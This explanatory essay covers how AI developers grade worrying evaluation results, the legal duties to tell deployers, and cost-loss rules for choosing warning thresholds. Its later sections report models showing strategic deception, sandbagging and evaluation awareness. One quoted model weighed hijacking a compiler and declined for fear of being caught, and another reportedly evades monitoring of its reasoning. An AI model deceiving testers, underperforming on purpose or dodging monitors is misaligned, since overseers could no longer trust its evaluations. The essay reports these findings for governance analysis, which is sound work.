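# When and how to warn deployers about elevated but nonspecific AI evaluation results

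## Evaluation results, deployers and warnings

Companies that build large AI models test them before release for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. The results are often worrying but unclear. When they are, the company has to decide what, if anything, to tell the organisations that will deploy its model.

Suppose a company tests a new model and finds that it breaks into practice networks much more often than its predecessor did. The result is below the level at which company policy would block a release, and the testers cannot name a likely attack, victim or date. A hospital is about to start using the model to summarize patient records, and a retailer is about to use it to answer shoppers' questions and look up their orders. A warning might prompt the hospital to isolate the model from the rest of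 its network, which is sensible and fairly cheap. It might instead prompt the hospital to cancel the project, which would not remove the danger, because a criminal with an account elsewhere could still use the same model to attack the hospital.

The developer is the company that builds and tests the model. The hospital and the retailer are deployers, meaning organisations that use a model in their own products or operations. The European Union's AI Act uses "deployer" more narrowly, for someone who uses a finished AI system. It calls a firm that builds such a system on another company's model a "downstream provider".

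### What the tests measure

This testing is usually called pre-deployment evaluation. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple evaluation for hacking. Testers give the model code that contains a weakness, and the model passes by exploiting the weakness to reach a hidden piece of information and submitting it. A pass is harder to interpret, because the model may have remembered a solution to the same weakness from its training data or looked the weakness up online. Testers can cut off internet access, but that makes the test less realistic because real attackers have it.

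Developers run many of these tests themselves. Some also bring in outside evaluators, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute test certain models before release. The nonprofit METR, one of these outside evaluators, compared twelve developers' published safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that nine set out when or how often to test, typically during training, before deployment and after deployment.

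A capability test measures what a model can do when testers push it to do its best. Other tests measure what the model tends to do, which researchers call its propensities. Testers give the model an ordinary job, leave open an opportunity to cheat or exceed its permissions, and count how often it takes the opportunity. A raised hacking capability is mostly a reason for the hospital to worry about people who might use the model to attack it from outside or hijack the copy inside. A raised propensity to exceed permissions makes the hospital's own copy a concern even if nobody attacks it.

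The current rules focus mainly on capability results. Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act, and those who sign commit to defining risk tiers by capability. In the passage that METR quotes, propensities are an optional addition.

### Signals, warnings and errors

An evaluation result is a graded signal when it places a model on a scale of risk, rather than only above or below one threshold. Microsoft's policy rates a model low, medium, high or critical in each area of danger. Even a developer with a single threshold usually learns more than which side of it the model is on, since Gekker and colleagues recommend testing both at the dangerous level and within some margin of it, to make progress towards the threshold visible. A graded signal can also be verbal, as when OpenAI reported that versions of its "deep research" model, before safeguards,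 were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats".

That finding was also nonspecific, meaning that it showed raised risk but left open which harm, in which setting, when, or through whom. Gekker and colleagues distinguish between threat models and risk scenarios. A threat model is a general route to harm, such as people without security training using AI to build attack tools. A risk scenario adds particulars like the class of target and the time-frame. For example, a talented programmer quickly writes ransomware with a model's help and sells it to several criminal groups. A nonspecific signal is evidence for the threat model but leaves most details of the risk scenario unknown. Even a very high evaluation result can be nonspecific.

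A warning is a message meant to change what its recipient does about a possible harm. A hacking score published deep inside a technical document is a warning only if somebody wrote it to make a reader act. The warning threshold is the level of a signal at which the developer sends the message. It can differ from the level at which the developer would hold the model back, and the right level depends partly on how the cost of protection compares with the loss it would prevent. Gekker and colleagues want experts to settle capability thresholds while they design the tests, because arguments at the final assessment do far more damage. The same advice seems sound for warning thresholds, because a developer with a launch date could otherwise raise them after seeing the scores.

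A false alarm is a warning not followed by the harm it warned of, and a miss is a harm that occurred without a warning. It is hard to tell whether a nonspecific warning was right. If the developer gives no date, the hospital can go a year without an incident and still not know whether the warning was mistaken. And if the hospital acts on the warning and prevents a break-in, the warning still counts as a false alarm.

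The expected number of false alarms depends heavily on the base rate, which is how often the harm occurs across all comparable cases, whatever their test results. Suppose two in every thousand deployments of comparable models end in a serious break-in, and a bad test result makes a break-in five times as likely. Then 990 of every thousand deployers who receive a warning will not have a serious break-in. Nobody can yet give a real figure for the base rate. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) reports that regulators and public databases disagree about what counts as an AI incident, and that AI, unlike other high-risk industries, has no widely adopted system for recording near misses.

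### Release, safeguards and warning

A developer with a worrying result has to decide whether to release the model, which safeguards to add, and whom to warn. These three decisions are easy to confuse with one another.

In deciding whether to release a model, a developer weighs everyone's benefit from it against everyone's risk. In choosing safeguards, the developer considers what it can do itself, such as refusing hacking requests, watching accounts for misuse, or limiting the strongest version to customers it has checked. A warning makes sense only if the recipient can do something that the developer cannot. The hospital, for example, can separate its networks and decide which records the model may open, which no developer can do from outside. So a developer might release the model with filters and also warn the hospital in case the filters fail. Or it might hold the model back but still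 warn the makers of vulnerable software, because it expects a rival's model to have the same ability soon.

Published safety policies mostly deal with release and safeguards. In METR's December 2025 comparison, all twelve policies describe safeguards for deployed models and nine give conditions for halting a deployment. METR sorts the policies' contents under nine headings, none of which is notice to deployers. An individual policy may still mention it, but it is not a standard element. The tests reflect the same priorities. Gekker and colleagues argue that an evaluation should start from a named decision, because that decision affects everything about the test's design. In their worked example, the decision is whether to allow deployment. A test designed for that decision may be of little help to a hospital choosing how to arrange its network.

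When people confuse them, a deployer may take a release as a sign that the model is safe, reasoning that the developer would never sell a dangerous one. The confusion also obscures the timing, since a developer can have a worrying result weeks before release. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic, another large developer, used Mythos Preview, a model with advanced abilities relevant to cyberattack, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. A warning sent during that period gives a deployer more notice than a document published on launch day.

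### What deployers learn from published documents

Deployers learn most of what they know about test results from a system card or model card, a document in which the developer describes a new model, its tests and its limits. Developers began publishing these cards voluntarily, but American state law now requires part of their contents. The hospital is more likely to learn of the raised hacking score through this requirement than through any other current legal duty.

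California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *California SB 53* (2025), requires developers to publish a "transparency report" by the day they make a new model available. Every covered developer must list basic facts such as intended uses and restrictions. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains all this satisfies the law. The reports are public, whereas similar disclosures in the EU go directly to regulators, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

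A developer can report a graded, nonspecific result this way, since the law does not require it to identify a victim or a date. But the law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a material risk that the model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. For hacking, the model must also carry out the attack without meaningful human oversight. A model that helps a criminal gang lock one hospital's files falls outside the definition because the harm is too small and people direct the attack, so the developer could lawfully leave that danger out of its summary. The developer may also redact material to protect cybersecurity, public safety or trade secrets, if it describes and explains the redaction as far as those concerns allow. The law does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk,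 except reasonable statements made in good faith, so a developer cannot simply publish reassurance that its own tests contradict.

New York's RAISE Act will add a second public document with much the same content as California's transparency reports. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026). The act requires the same reports as California and defines catastrophic risk in the same way, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

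Neither state requires the developer to send the report to anyone. The hospital has to find the report and work out what a summary written for the general public means for its own network.

### Reports that go to the authorities

Both states also require reports of "critical safety incidents", but a deployer would almost never learn of a test result from them. Three of the four kinds of incident in AGORA's copy of the California statute involve harm that has already happened. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, but it excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it. A high score on a hacking test would not qualify, though a model tricking its monitors during an ordinary hacking test might.

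These reports go to officials in any case. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident to its Office of Emergency Services. New York allows 72 hours, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains, and the reports go to a new office in its Department of Financial Services. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states require the developer to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes New York's rule. California exempts the reports from its public records law. Its emergency office will publish anonymised, aggregated information once a year from 2027, which may be all the hospital ever sees. The EU's rules on "serious incidents" apply at an even later stage because, as Sidhu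 and colleagues point out, the definition depends on harm that has already occurred.

### The EU's duties towards downstream companies

Only the EU obliges a developer to give information directly to companies that build on its model. Under Article 53, the developer must put its evaluation results in technical documentation that the EU's AI Office and national authorities can request. Those companies receive separate documents, which must give them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model.

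A downstream provider could argue that those words cover a raised ability to break into networks, since that is surely a capability, but the required minimum contents suggest otherwise. The Commission's text of Annex XII lists items such as the model's intended tasks, licence, number of parameters and the origin of its training data, but not evaluation results or estimates of risk. The developer may also withhold trade secrets and confidential business information. A company that wants more has to ask for it. AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) commits developers who signed the Code to supply further information that a downstream provider needs for a good understanding of the model, normally within 14 days of the request. But a retailer that hasn't heard about a hacking score has no reason to make a request. And if it bought its shopping assistant from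 a software firm, that firm is the downstream provider, and Article 53 gives the retailer no claim on the developer.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Developers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. Downstream providers who think a developer has broken the rules can complain through the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).

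Deployers in the Act's narrow sense get their information from the supplier of the finished system, and only if the Act classes that system as high-risk. High-risk systems include AI used in employment and AI inside medical devices, so the class could cover a tool that screens the retailer's job applicants or a diagnostic machine at the hospital. The Commission's text of Article 13 requires instructions that disclose any known or foreseeable circumstance of use, including foreseeable misuse, that may lead to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. A nonspecific signal is hard to disclose this way, because the supplier must connect the risk to a circumstance in which people use that particular system. The instructions must also state the system's level of cybersecurity, but this covers how well the system resists attack, not how well the underlying model can attack others.

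In the Commission's text, Article 20 covers problems found after sale. A supplier with reason to think that a high-risk system breaks the Act's rules must fix, disable or withdraw it and inform deployers where applicable. A worrying test result for the model inside the system is not by itself a breach. If the supplier learns that the system presents a risk in the Act's sense, it must investigate and notify the market surveillance authorities, but this part of the article does not require it to notify deployers generally.

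Neither article applies yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved their start date for uses such as employment from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and their start date for medical devices to 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. Until then, a hospital that wants to be told about a worrying test result before it connects a new model would do best to require this in its contract.

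## How developers grade risk below their critical thresholds

A hospital that reads a developer's test results will more often learn that the model has come close to a dangerous level, or that the developer cannot tell whether it has reached one, than that the model is simply dangerous or safe. Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models, publishes findings of both kinds. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) describes the procedure behind them.

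### Critical levels and the tests for them

The framework's main thresholds are its critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. To set a level, DeepMind identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then the minimum set of abilities it would need to do so. The levels cover help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, help with cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation of people, and speeding up or automating AI research. A model reaches the cyber level when it gives attackers enough extra help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. DeepMind calls this help "uplift" and measures it against a world without generative AI.

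Because no test measures expected harm directly, DeepMind estimates how near a model is to each level by running what it calls early warning evaluations, which target particular threats. It does this before first releasing a new frontier model outside Google, although it may skip the assessment for a low-risk release to a few trusted testers. For later versions of the same model, it checks whether abilities have grown materially, and repeats the full assessment only if the growth could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. DeepMind concedes that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a similar difficulty across the industry in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). All its member companies have published frameworks that cover advanced cyber threats, but the forum still finds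 it challenging to set thresholds for those threats and test against them.

### Alert thresholds and the safety buffer

Google DeepMind tests models at intervals, so a model that it trains between two rounds could reach a critical level before anyone measures it. To guard against this, DeepMind sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level and calls the gap a safety buffer. If a model stays under the alert threshold, DeepMind assumes that no model it develops before the next regular round will reach the critical level (*Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, 2026).

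Suppose a critical level corresponds to a score of 80 on some test, and scores rise by at most 10 points between rounds. The alert threshold then has to be 70 or lower. The successor to a model that scores 68, which is under the threshold, could reach at most 78, while the successor to one that scores 74 could reach 84. If *c* is the critical level, *g* the fastest plausible rise per month and *T* the number of months between rounds, the alert threshold should be no higher than *c* − *gT*, and lower still to allow for measurement error. DeepMind's real thresholds may also draw on expert judgement, so they need not be a single number. But the same logic explains why DeepMind can respond to faster progress by testing more often, which reduces *T*, or by adjusting the alert threshold.

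The buffer depends on how much ability rises between tests, not on the number of releases. Releases have become more frequent. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon two weeks after it made Gemini 4 Argon widely available, according to Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier*. But on one cybersecurity benchmark, CWE-bench, Carbon scored 71% and Argon 68%. DeepMind also runs extra tests when it detects a significant jump in capability.

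When a model crosses an alert threshold, DeepMind can no longer assume that its next models will stay below the critical level. The crossing is mainly information about the near future, but a deployer could easily misread it as a finding that the current model is dangerous.

The April 2026 version of DeepMind's framework added tracked capability levels, which cover harm that is significant but not severe. A model reaches the first of the two levels set so far when it helps people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of CBRN attacks causing significant harm. The second covers stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to get around basic oversight and find out relevant facts about where and how it is running. Reaching an alert threshold means a later model may make severe harm possible, while reaching a tracked level means the current model could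 already contribute to a smaller harm. DeepMind has not set a tracked level for cyber, so none would apply to a model that made ordinary ransomware attacks on single hospitals easier without adding harm on a severe scale.

### Moving a threshold after a model crosses it

After a model crosses an alert threshold, DeepMind assesses how close it is to the critical level, consults outside experts if needed, and writes a response plan. Most plans consist mainly of safeguards, which can include protecting the model's files from theft. The framework also allows DeepMind to update the alert threshold if it judges that the risks remain acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level.

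Letting DeepMind raise an alert threshold makes sense, because if the threshold is too low, every later model will cross it and the crossings will no longer give its staff useful information. But DeepMind decides whether the threshold was wrong after it has seen the result, and a higher threshold would save it work. Gekker and colleagues warn against this kind of after-the-fact argument. The two conditions limit DeepMind's freedom somewhat, but DeepMind itself judges whether they are met, and the framework doesn't require it to announce the change. A deployer comparing two model cards therefore can't be sure that the alert threshold was the same for both.

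A revision of the whole framework in 2025 had a similar effect on DeepMind's CBRN results. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the CBRN alert threshold, but Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) states that the newer Gemini 3 Pro did not reach it under the revised framework, which the company considered better calibrated to real-world harm. Gemini 3 Pro was no weaker at biology, as its scores on LAB-Bench, a set of tests of biology research skills, rose significantly and its score on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories did not change significantly.

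DeepMind may well be right that the new threshold tracks harm more closely. Its experts found that Gemini 3 Pro mostly helped people find public information faster, and that its answers lacked the detail an attacker with few resources would need. Still, a deployer who looked only at whether each model had crossed the threshold would have concluded that Google's models had become less capable in this area.

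### Gemini's cyber results

Cyber has the longest run of results between an alert threshold and a critical level. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model to reach the cyber alert threshold, and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro also reached it. DeepMind concluded each time that the model was below the critical level.

DeepMind published the most detail about Gemini 3 Pro, in November 2025. The main test had 12 hard challenges at the level of an experienced security professional, each a single step in an attack, such as writing code to exploit a known weakness. The model could run commands and scripts and search the web. DeepMind gave models between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. Gemini 2.5 models had solved 6 of the 12, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11.

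DeepMind had expected these challenges to become too easy for models, so it had also commissioned 13 harder ones that simulate whole attacks. The model might have to scout a target, exploit a weakness, map the network behind it and then exploit a second weakness. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of the 13 challenges end to end. DeepMind relied on this result to confirm that the model was still below the critical level.

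The February 2026 card for Gemini 3.1 Pro has less detail. DeepMind reported an increase in cyber capabilities over Gemini 3 Pro but gave no cyber scores. The model again reached the alert threshold but still did not provide the uplift that the critical level requires. In Deep Think mode, it performed considerably worse once DeepMind accounted for the cost of computation, and it showed no sign of higher capability even with a great deal of computation. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed below the alert thresholds in the other areas, from CBRN to misalignment.

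The status "alert threshold reached, critical level not reached" covers a model that solved half the hard challenges, one that solved nearly all of them, and a third that was stronger still. Once one model has reached the alert threshold, a deployer needs the scores to follow the trend.

The next model with detailed published findings was Gemini 4 Argon, in October 2026. The central finding in the executive summary of its safety report, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, is that DeepMind "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching several significant capability thresholds", where "unmitigated" means without safeguards. The thresholds are the critical levels for cyber and for CBRN as it applies to biological information, and the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness. DeepMind added safeguards in response.

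That wording is hard to place on DeepMind's own scale. A model past an alert threshold is by definition approaching the critical level, and Gemini models had been past the cyber alert threshold since Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the statement about cyber adds almost nothing if read literally. DeepMind presumably meant more, since the same summary reports "a significant step up in capability". thezvi also found the report's table of thresholds confusing.

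### "Cannot rule out"

Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro report describes a formal category, "cannot rule out being at the CCL" (critical capability level), for models that may have reached a critical level. DeepMind allows a safety margin for gaps in its tests and in its understanding of the threats, and if the evidence doesn't exclude the critical level, it adds safeguards accordingly. This category reflects how much DeepMind knows, whereas a report that a model has crossed an alert threshold states how capable DeepMind believes the model is.

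In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI's safety policy has two main levels, High and Critical. The company treated ChatGPT agent as High for biological and chemical risk as a precaution, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

When developers could not rule out that a model had reached a critical level, they have sometimes later concluded that it had and sometimes that it had not. DeepMind at first could not rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the critical level for CBRN, but concluded after further analysis that it had not. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level in cyber. On 1 September it designated Astra its first model at that level,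 so a deployer would have been wrong to dismiss the August statement as routine caution.

Two cases are far too few to estimate how often the doubt turns out to be justified, and the phrase doesn't correspond to any particular probability. A developer might use it because a model did very well on thorough tests, or because the tests were too easy or too few to show anything. A deployer has reason to prepare if the model did well on thorough tests, and reason to ask for better tests if they were inadequate. The difference matters less to the developer, which may want the same safeguards either way.

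Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns help with known weapons, and CB-2 concerns help with novel ones. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. This grade is more definite than "cannot rule out", which leaves open whether a model has reached a given level. But the hospital still could not use it to work out what to change in its own network.

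### What a grade leaves open

A grade can leave open which harm will occur, in which setting, when, and through whom. Some of this uncertainty comes from how the tests are designed, and some would remain under any test.

DeepMind's 12 hard cyber challenges test four skills: gathering information about a target, building attack tools, using them, and staying hidden. DeepMind chose these skills by studying real attacks and working out what the attackers needed to be able to do. The attacks it studied in its wider work on cyber risk included ransomware, data theft, espionage, attacks on critical national infrastructure, and worms, which are programs that spread by themselves. Because different attacks share these skills, one set of challenges efficiently provides evidence about many of them, but a high score doesn't show which kind of harm to expect. A hospital couldn't tell from the score whether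 to expect criminals to steal its records or to lock them.

The setting is uncertain because testers examine a model under conditions that most deployers never create. In DeepMind's cyber tests, the model can run commands and search the web, while the hospital's copy may only be able to read a patient's record and summarise it. DeepMind treats a small private deployment as potentially much less risky than a large public one. It also considers which other models are available, and may judge that its own release adds little risk if a rival already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. That is a reasonable way to decide on a release, but the hospital has to defend itself against people using any of those models, so its total risk could be high even if Gemini's contribution is small.

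An alert threshold includes a forecast of when a later model may reach the critical level. The forecast does not cover when an attack will happen, because that depends on somebody deciding to carry one out. Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed an alert threshold in 2025, but the hospital could not tell from this whether an attack would come in a month, in several years or never.

Who would cause the harm is also partly open. DeepMind's critical level for CBRN refers to people with low to medium resources, but its cyber level does not mention any type of attacker. Testing sometimes narrows the possibilities. For example, outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro could save time for technically trained people seeking to misuse chemistry or biology, but was of little use to less trained people and sometimes hindered them.

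A model's own behaviour could also cause harm. Other outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. DeepMind's experts thought this could affect users in rare situations where companies let the model act on its own. They considered severe harm very unlikely because the model was not good enough at stealth and situational awareness. The model had not crossed any threshold, but a retailer whose assistant can change customers' orders might find this result more useful than any of the weapons results.

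Developers could make some findings more specific by running trials with novices to learn more about who benefits from a model, or by testing it in a copy of a hospital's network to learn more about that setting. The timing of any misuse would be much harder to predict, because it depends on the plans of people the testers don't know.

### Why the level is uncertain too

The grade itself may be wrong, partly because developers have few hard tasks to test with. On DeepMind's 12-challenge test, one challenge changes the score by more than 8 percentage points. The result of 0 out of 13 on the simulated attacks makes a high success rate unlikely but can't rule out a modest one. If the 13 challenges were a random sample from a large collection of similar ones, and the model could solve one in five of that collection, the chance that it would fail all 13 would be 0.8 to the power of 13, or about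 5.5%. An attacker with many possible targets may need only a modest success rate.

Time horizons show how far such measurements can diverge. METR defines a model's time horizon as how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR published three figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and over 270 hours. All three are for the same model, so the differences come from the measurement. METR did not regard the figures as robust. When a model can complete most of the testers' longest tasks, few tasks remain to show where its limit lies, so small choices in the analysis can change the estimate a lot.

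Results also depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out a model's abilities. DeepMind's range of 10 to 200 attempts shows how much this could matter. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a challenge on each independent attempt, it has about a 10% chance of solving it at least once in 10 attempts and about an 87% chance in 200. In its framework, Google DeepMind warns that outsiders may put much more effort into eliciting dangerous abilities than it puts into assessing them, and concludes that its tests need to be conservative. For this reason, it tries to supply suitable software tools and enough computation. A model that fails a test with the help it was given might still succeed with more.

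A score can also be too high. Gemini 3 Pro's score of 11 included two challenges it solved through shortcuts the designers had not intended. DeepMind's experts read the records of those attempts, decided that the model could probably have solved both challenges properly, and counted them. If they were wrong, the true score was 9, still well above the 6 that earlier models achieved.

A third problem is evaluation awareness. A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. It might deliberately do badly in a capability test, or follow the rules in a propensity test because it expects someone to check. Either would make the result look too reassuring. The result could also look too alarming if a model breaks a rule only because it has concluded that the situation is artificial and nobody will be harmed.

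This concern has grown with the latest Gemini models. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded almost every time on three tests of situational awareness that no earlier model had solved consistently. In one, the model must detect that its settings prevent it from writing a long enough answer, and then change them. Gemini 3.1 Pro was inconsistent on other tests, so it remained below the alert threshold. The CBRN assessment in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance.

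thezvi judges that Argon's awareness of tests is much higher, and finds evidence in both directions on whether this affects its results. He quotes a passage of Argon's reasoning about whether to hijack a compiler, a program that turns code into a form that computers can run. Argon rejected the idea because "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". One striking quotation can't show how common such reasoning is. It does illustrate why good behaviour in a test may not carry over to a hospital, where the model might not expect researchers to be watching.

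Developers can look for signs of this in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. DeepMind found that 99.98% of Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning records appeared comprehensible. But according to thezvi, Argon can often defeat this sort of monitoring when it has a motive to, though it then performs worse on hard tasks. The check is probably more reliable for difficult attacks than for simple ones.

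### Who hears about a graded result

The disclosure clause in DeepMind's framework does not cover most graded results. It applies when DeepMind finds that a model has reached a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety. DeepMind then "aims" to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities, where this would help make frontier AI safer. The information may include evaluation results and plans for safeguards. DeepMind may also consider telling "other external organizations", to promote shared learning and coordinate efforts to reduce the risk. Deployers could be among them, but the clause does not mention deployers.

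Gemini 3.1 Pro's cyber result would not have triggered the clause, because the model was below the critical level. When a model crosses an alert threshold, the framework requires an assessment and a response plan, and neither has to include a message to anyone who uses the model. DeepMind responded by continuing its own safeguards and reporting the crossing in the public model card.

Some companies have closer contact with Google through its Fairwind Program. The program's 650 partners, including the security firms CrowdStrike and Wiz, work with Google on cyber defence, safety measures and other matters, according to Hindustan Times. Google first gave a select group of cybersecurity experts access to Gemini 4 Carbon and planned to extend access gradually through the program. A hospital might benefit indirectly if its security supplier is a partner.

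Other deployers have to rely on the published cards, apart from whatever the law or a contract obliges Google to tell them. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists at least seven Gemini-related cards that the company published or updated between 26 August and 5 November 2026. It updated Argon's card on 13 October, so a retailer that had read the card at launch would have needed to read it again.

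## Choosing a threshold from the costs of false alarms and misses

A deployer that learns of a graded result has to decide whether to spend money on protection, and the developer has to decide which results to warn about. Both decisions depend on how much false alarms and misses cost. Weather forecasters have worked on the same problem since the 1920s, and their standard tool for it is the cost-loss model.

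### The cost-loss rule

Suppose the hospital can isolate a new model from the rest of its network at a cost *C*. If it doesn't and an attack occurs, it loses a larger sum *L*. Assume for now that isolation would prevent the whole loss.

Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, compares the average expense of the two choices when the probability of harm is *p*. Protecting costs *C* every time. Not protecting costs *L* in a fraction *p* of cases and nothing in the rest, which averages *pL*. Protecting is therefore cheaper when *C* < *pL*, or

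*p* > *C*/*L*.

The fraction *C*/*L* is the cost-loss ratio. If isolation costs $20,000 and prevents a loss of $1 million, the ratio is 2%, and the hospital should isolate the model whenever the probability of an attack is above 2%.

Most of that spending will look wasted afterwards. If the hospital faced a 3% risk a hundred times, it would spend $2 million on protection and see about three attacks, which would have cost it $3 million without protection. *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, a post on an online forum, describes villagers who stop listening to the boy after two days without a wolf and are eaten by one on the third. People should expect a long run of false alarms when the probability is low, even if the estimate is correct.

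A commenter on the post distinguishes between a boy who says every day that a wolf might come and a boy who shouts whenever he thinks there is a 5% chance that one is already in the village. Nonspecific AI results are mostly like the first boy's warning, because they describe a continuing risk with no date. To use the rule, the hospital has to make *C* and *p* cover the same period, for example by comparing a year of isolation with the chance of an attack during that year.

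Cost-loss ratios can be very low in practice. Richardson collects estimates of 3% for raisin growers deciding whether to protect drying fruit, 1% to 12% for airlines deciding how much fuel to load, and 12.5% for gritting roads in winter. People with ratios like these should often act on a forecast that will probably be wrong.

Without a forecast, a deployer can only compare its ratio with the base rate of harm, and then either always protect or never protect. A test result helps the deployer only if it moves the probability of harm from one side of that ratio to the other.

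### Moving the threshold

Evaluation results usually come as scores, not probabilities, so somebody has to choose a score at which to act. Signal detection theory describes that choice. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, illustrate it with a test for glaucoma. In their example, pressure ranges from 0 to 40 units in healthy eyes and from 10 to 50 in diseased eyes, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. CREATE (2022), a security research centre at the University of Southern California, describes the same overlap between dangerous and harmless people in airport screening, and expects it to remain however accurate the algorithm becomes.

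Because harmful and harmless cases overlap, moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The hit rate is the share of harmful cases that lead to a warning, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that do. In a breast cancer example from Swets and colleagues, a doctor who orders further tests when the probability of cancer after a scan is above 5% finds 80 of every 100 cancers and alarms 20 of every 100 healthy women. Lowering the threshold to 2% raises these numbers to 95 and 50, without changing how well the scan distinguishes women with cancer from healthy women.

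Plotting the hit rate against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold gives a curve, known as the receiver operating characteristic or ROC curve. The best point on it depends on costs and on the base rate. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, shows that average loss is lowest where the slope of the curve equals

*C*/(*L* − *C*) × (1 − *s*)/*s*,

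where *s* is the base rate. The first fraction compares the cost of a false alarm, *C*, with the saving from a hit, which is *L* − *C* because the deployer still pays for protection. The second is the number of harmless cases for each harmful one. When harm is rare or protection is expensive, the required slope is steep and the threshold should be strict.

This is the cost-loss rule in another form. The slope at a given score is that score's frequency among harmful cases divided by its frequency among harmless ones. Multiplying the slope by the odds of harm before the test gives the odds after it. At the best threshold, those odds correspond to a probability of *C*/*L*.

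The best threshold can depend heavily on the base rate. Kaivanto and Steel (2019), in *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values*, imagine using one tuberculosis test in three countries, and assume that wrongly diagnosing a healthy person is always 1/400 as bad as missing a case. With the American prevalence of 0.05%, the best threshold is so strict that doctors would find only 14% of cases, while wrongly flagging 1.6% of healthy people. With Romania's 0.12%, they would find 40% and wrongly flag 10%. In Lusaka province in Zambia, where prevalence was 0.87%, they would find 96% and wrongly flag 78%. The same test score could therefore justify treating a patient in Lusaka but not in the United States. Similarly, the same score on a hacking evaluation could justify action at a hospital that criminals often attack, but not at a firm they usually ignore.

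### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that in 5% of comparable deployments, the deployer would suffer serious harm within a year unless it protected itself. The developer grades its models low, elevated or high. Of the deployments that would end in harm, 10% use a model graded low, 50% one graded elevated and 40% one graded high. Among the harmless deployments, the shares are 75%, 23% and 2%.

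In 10,000 deployments, 500 would end in harm and 9,500 would not. They divide as follows.

| Grade | Harmful | Harmless | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50 | 7,125 | 0.7% |
| Elevated | 250 | 2,185 | 10% |
| High | 200 | 190 | 51% |

The last column uses Bayes' rule to give the share of deployments with each grade that are harmful. For "elevated", this is 250 out of 2,435, or about 10%. A deployer with an elevated grade that heard only that half of all harmful deployments had that grade might put its own risk near 50%, about five times too high.

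Deployer A, the hospital, can spend $20,000 to avert a loss of $1 million, so its cost-loss ratio is 2%. It should act on both "elevated" and "high". Deployer B, the retailer, can spend $20,000 to avert a loss of $60,000. Its ratio is 33%, so it should act only on "high".

The next table gives the average cost per deployment, counting both protection and unprevented losses.

| Policy | Hospital (A) | Retailer (B) |
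|---|---|---|
| Never protect | $50,000 | $3,000 |
| Protect on "high" only | $30,780 | $2,580 |
| Protect on "elevated" or "high" | $10,650 | $5,950 |
| Always protect | $20,000 | $20,000 |

### Why one threshold does not suit every deployer

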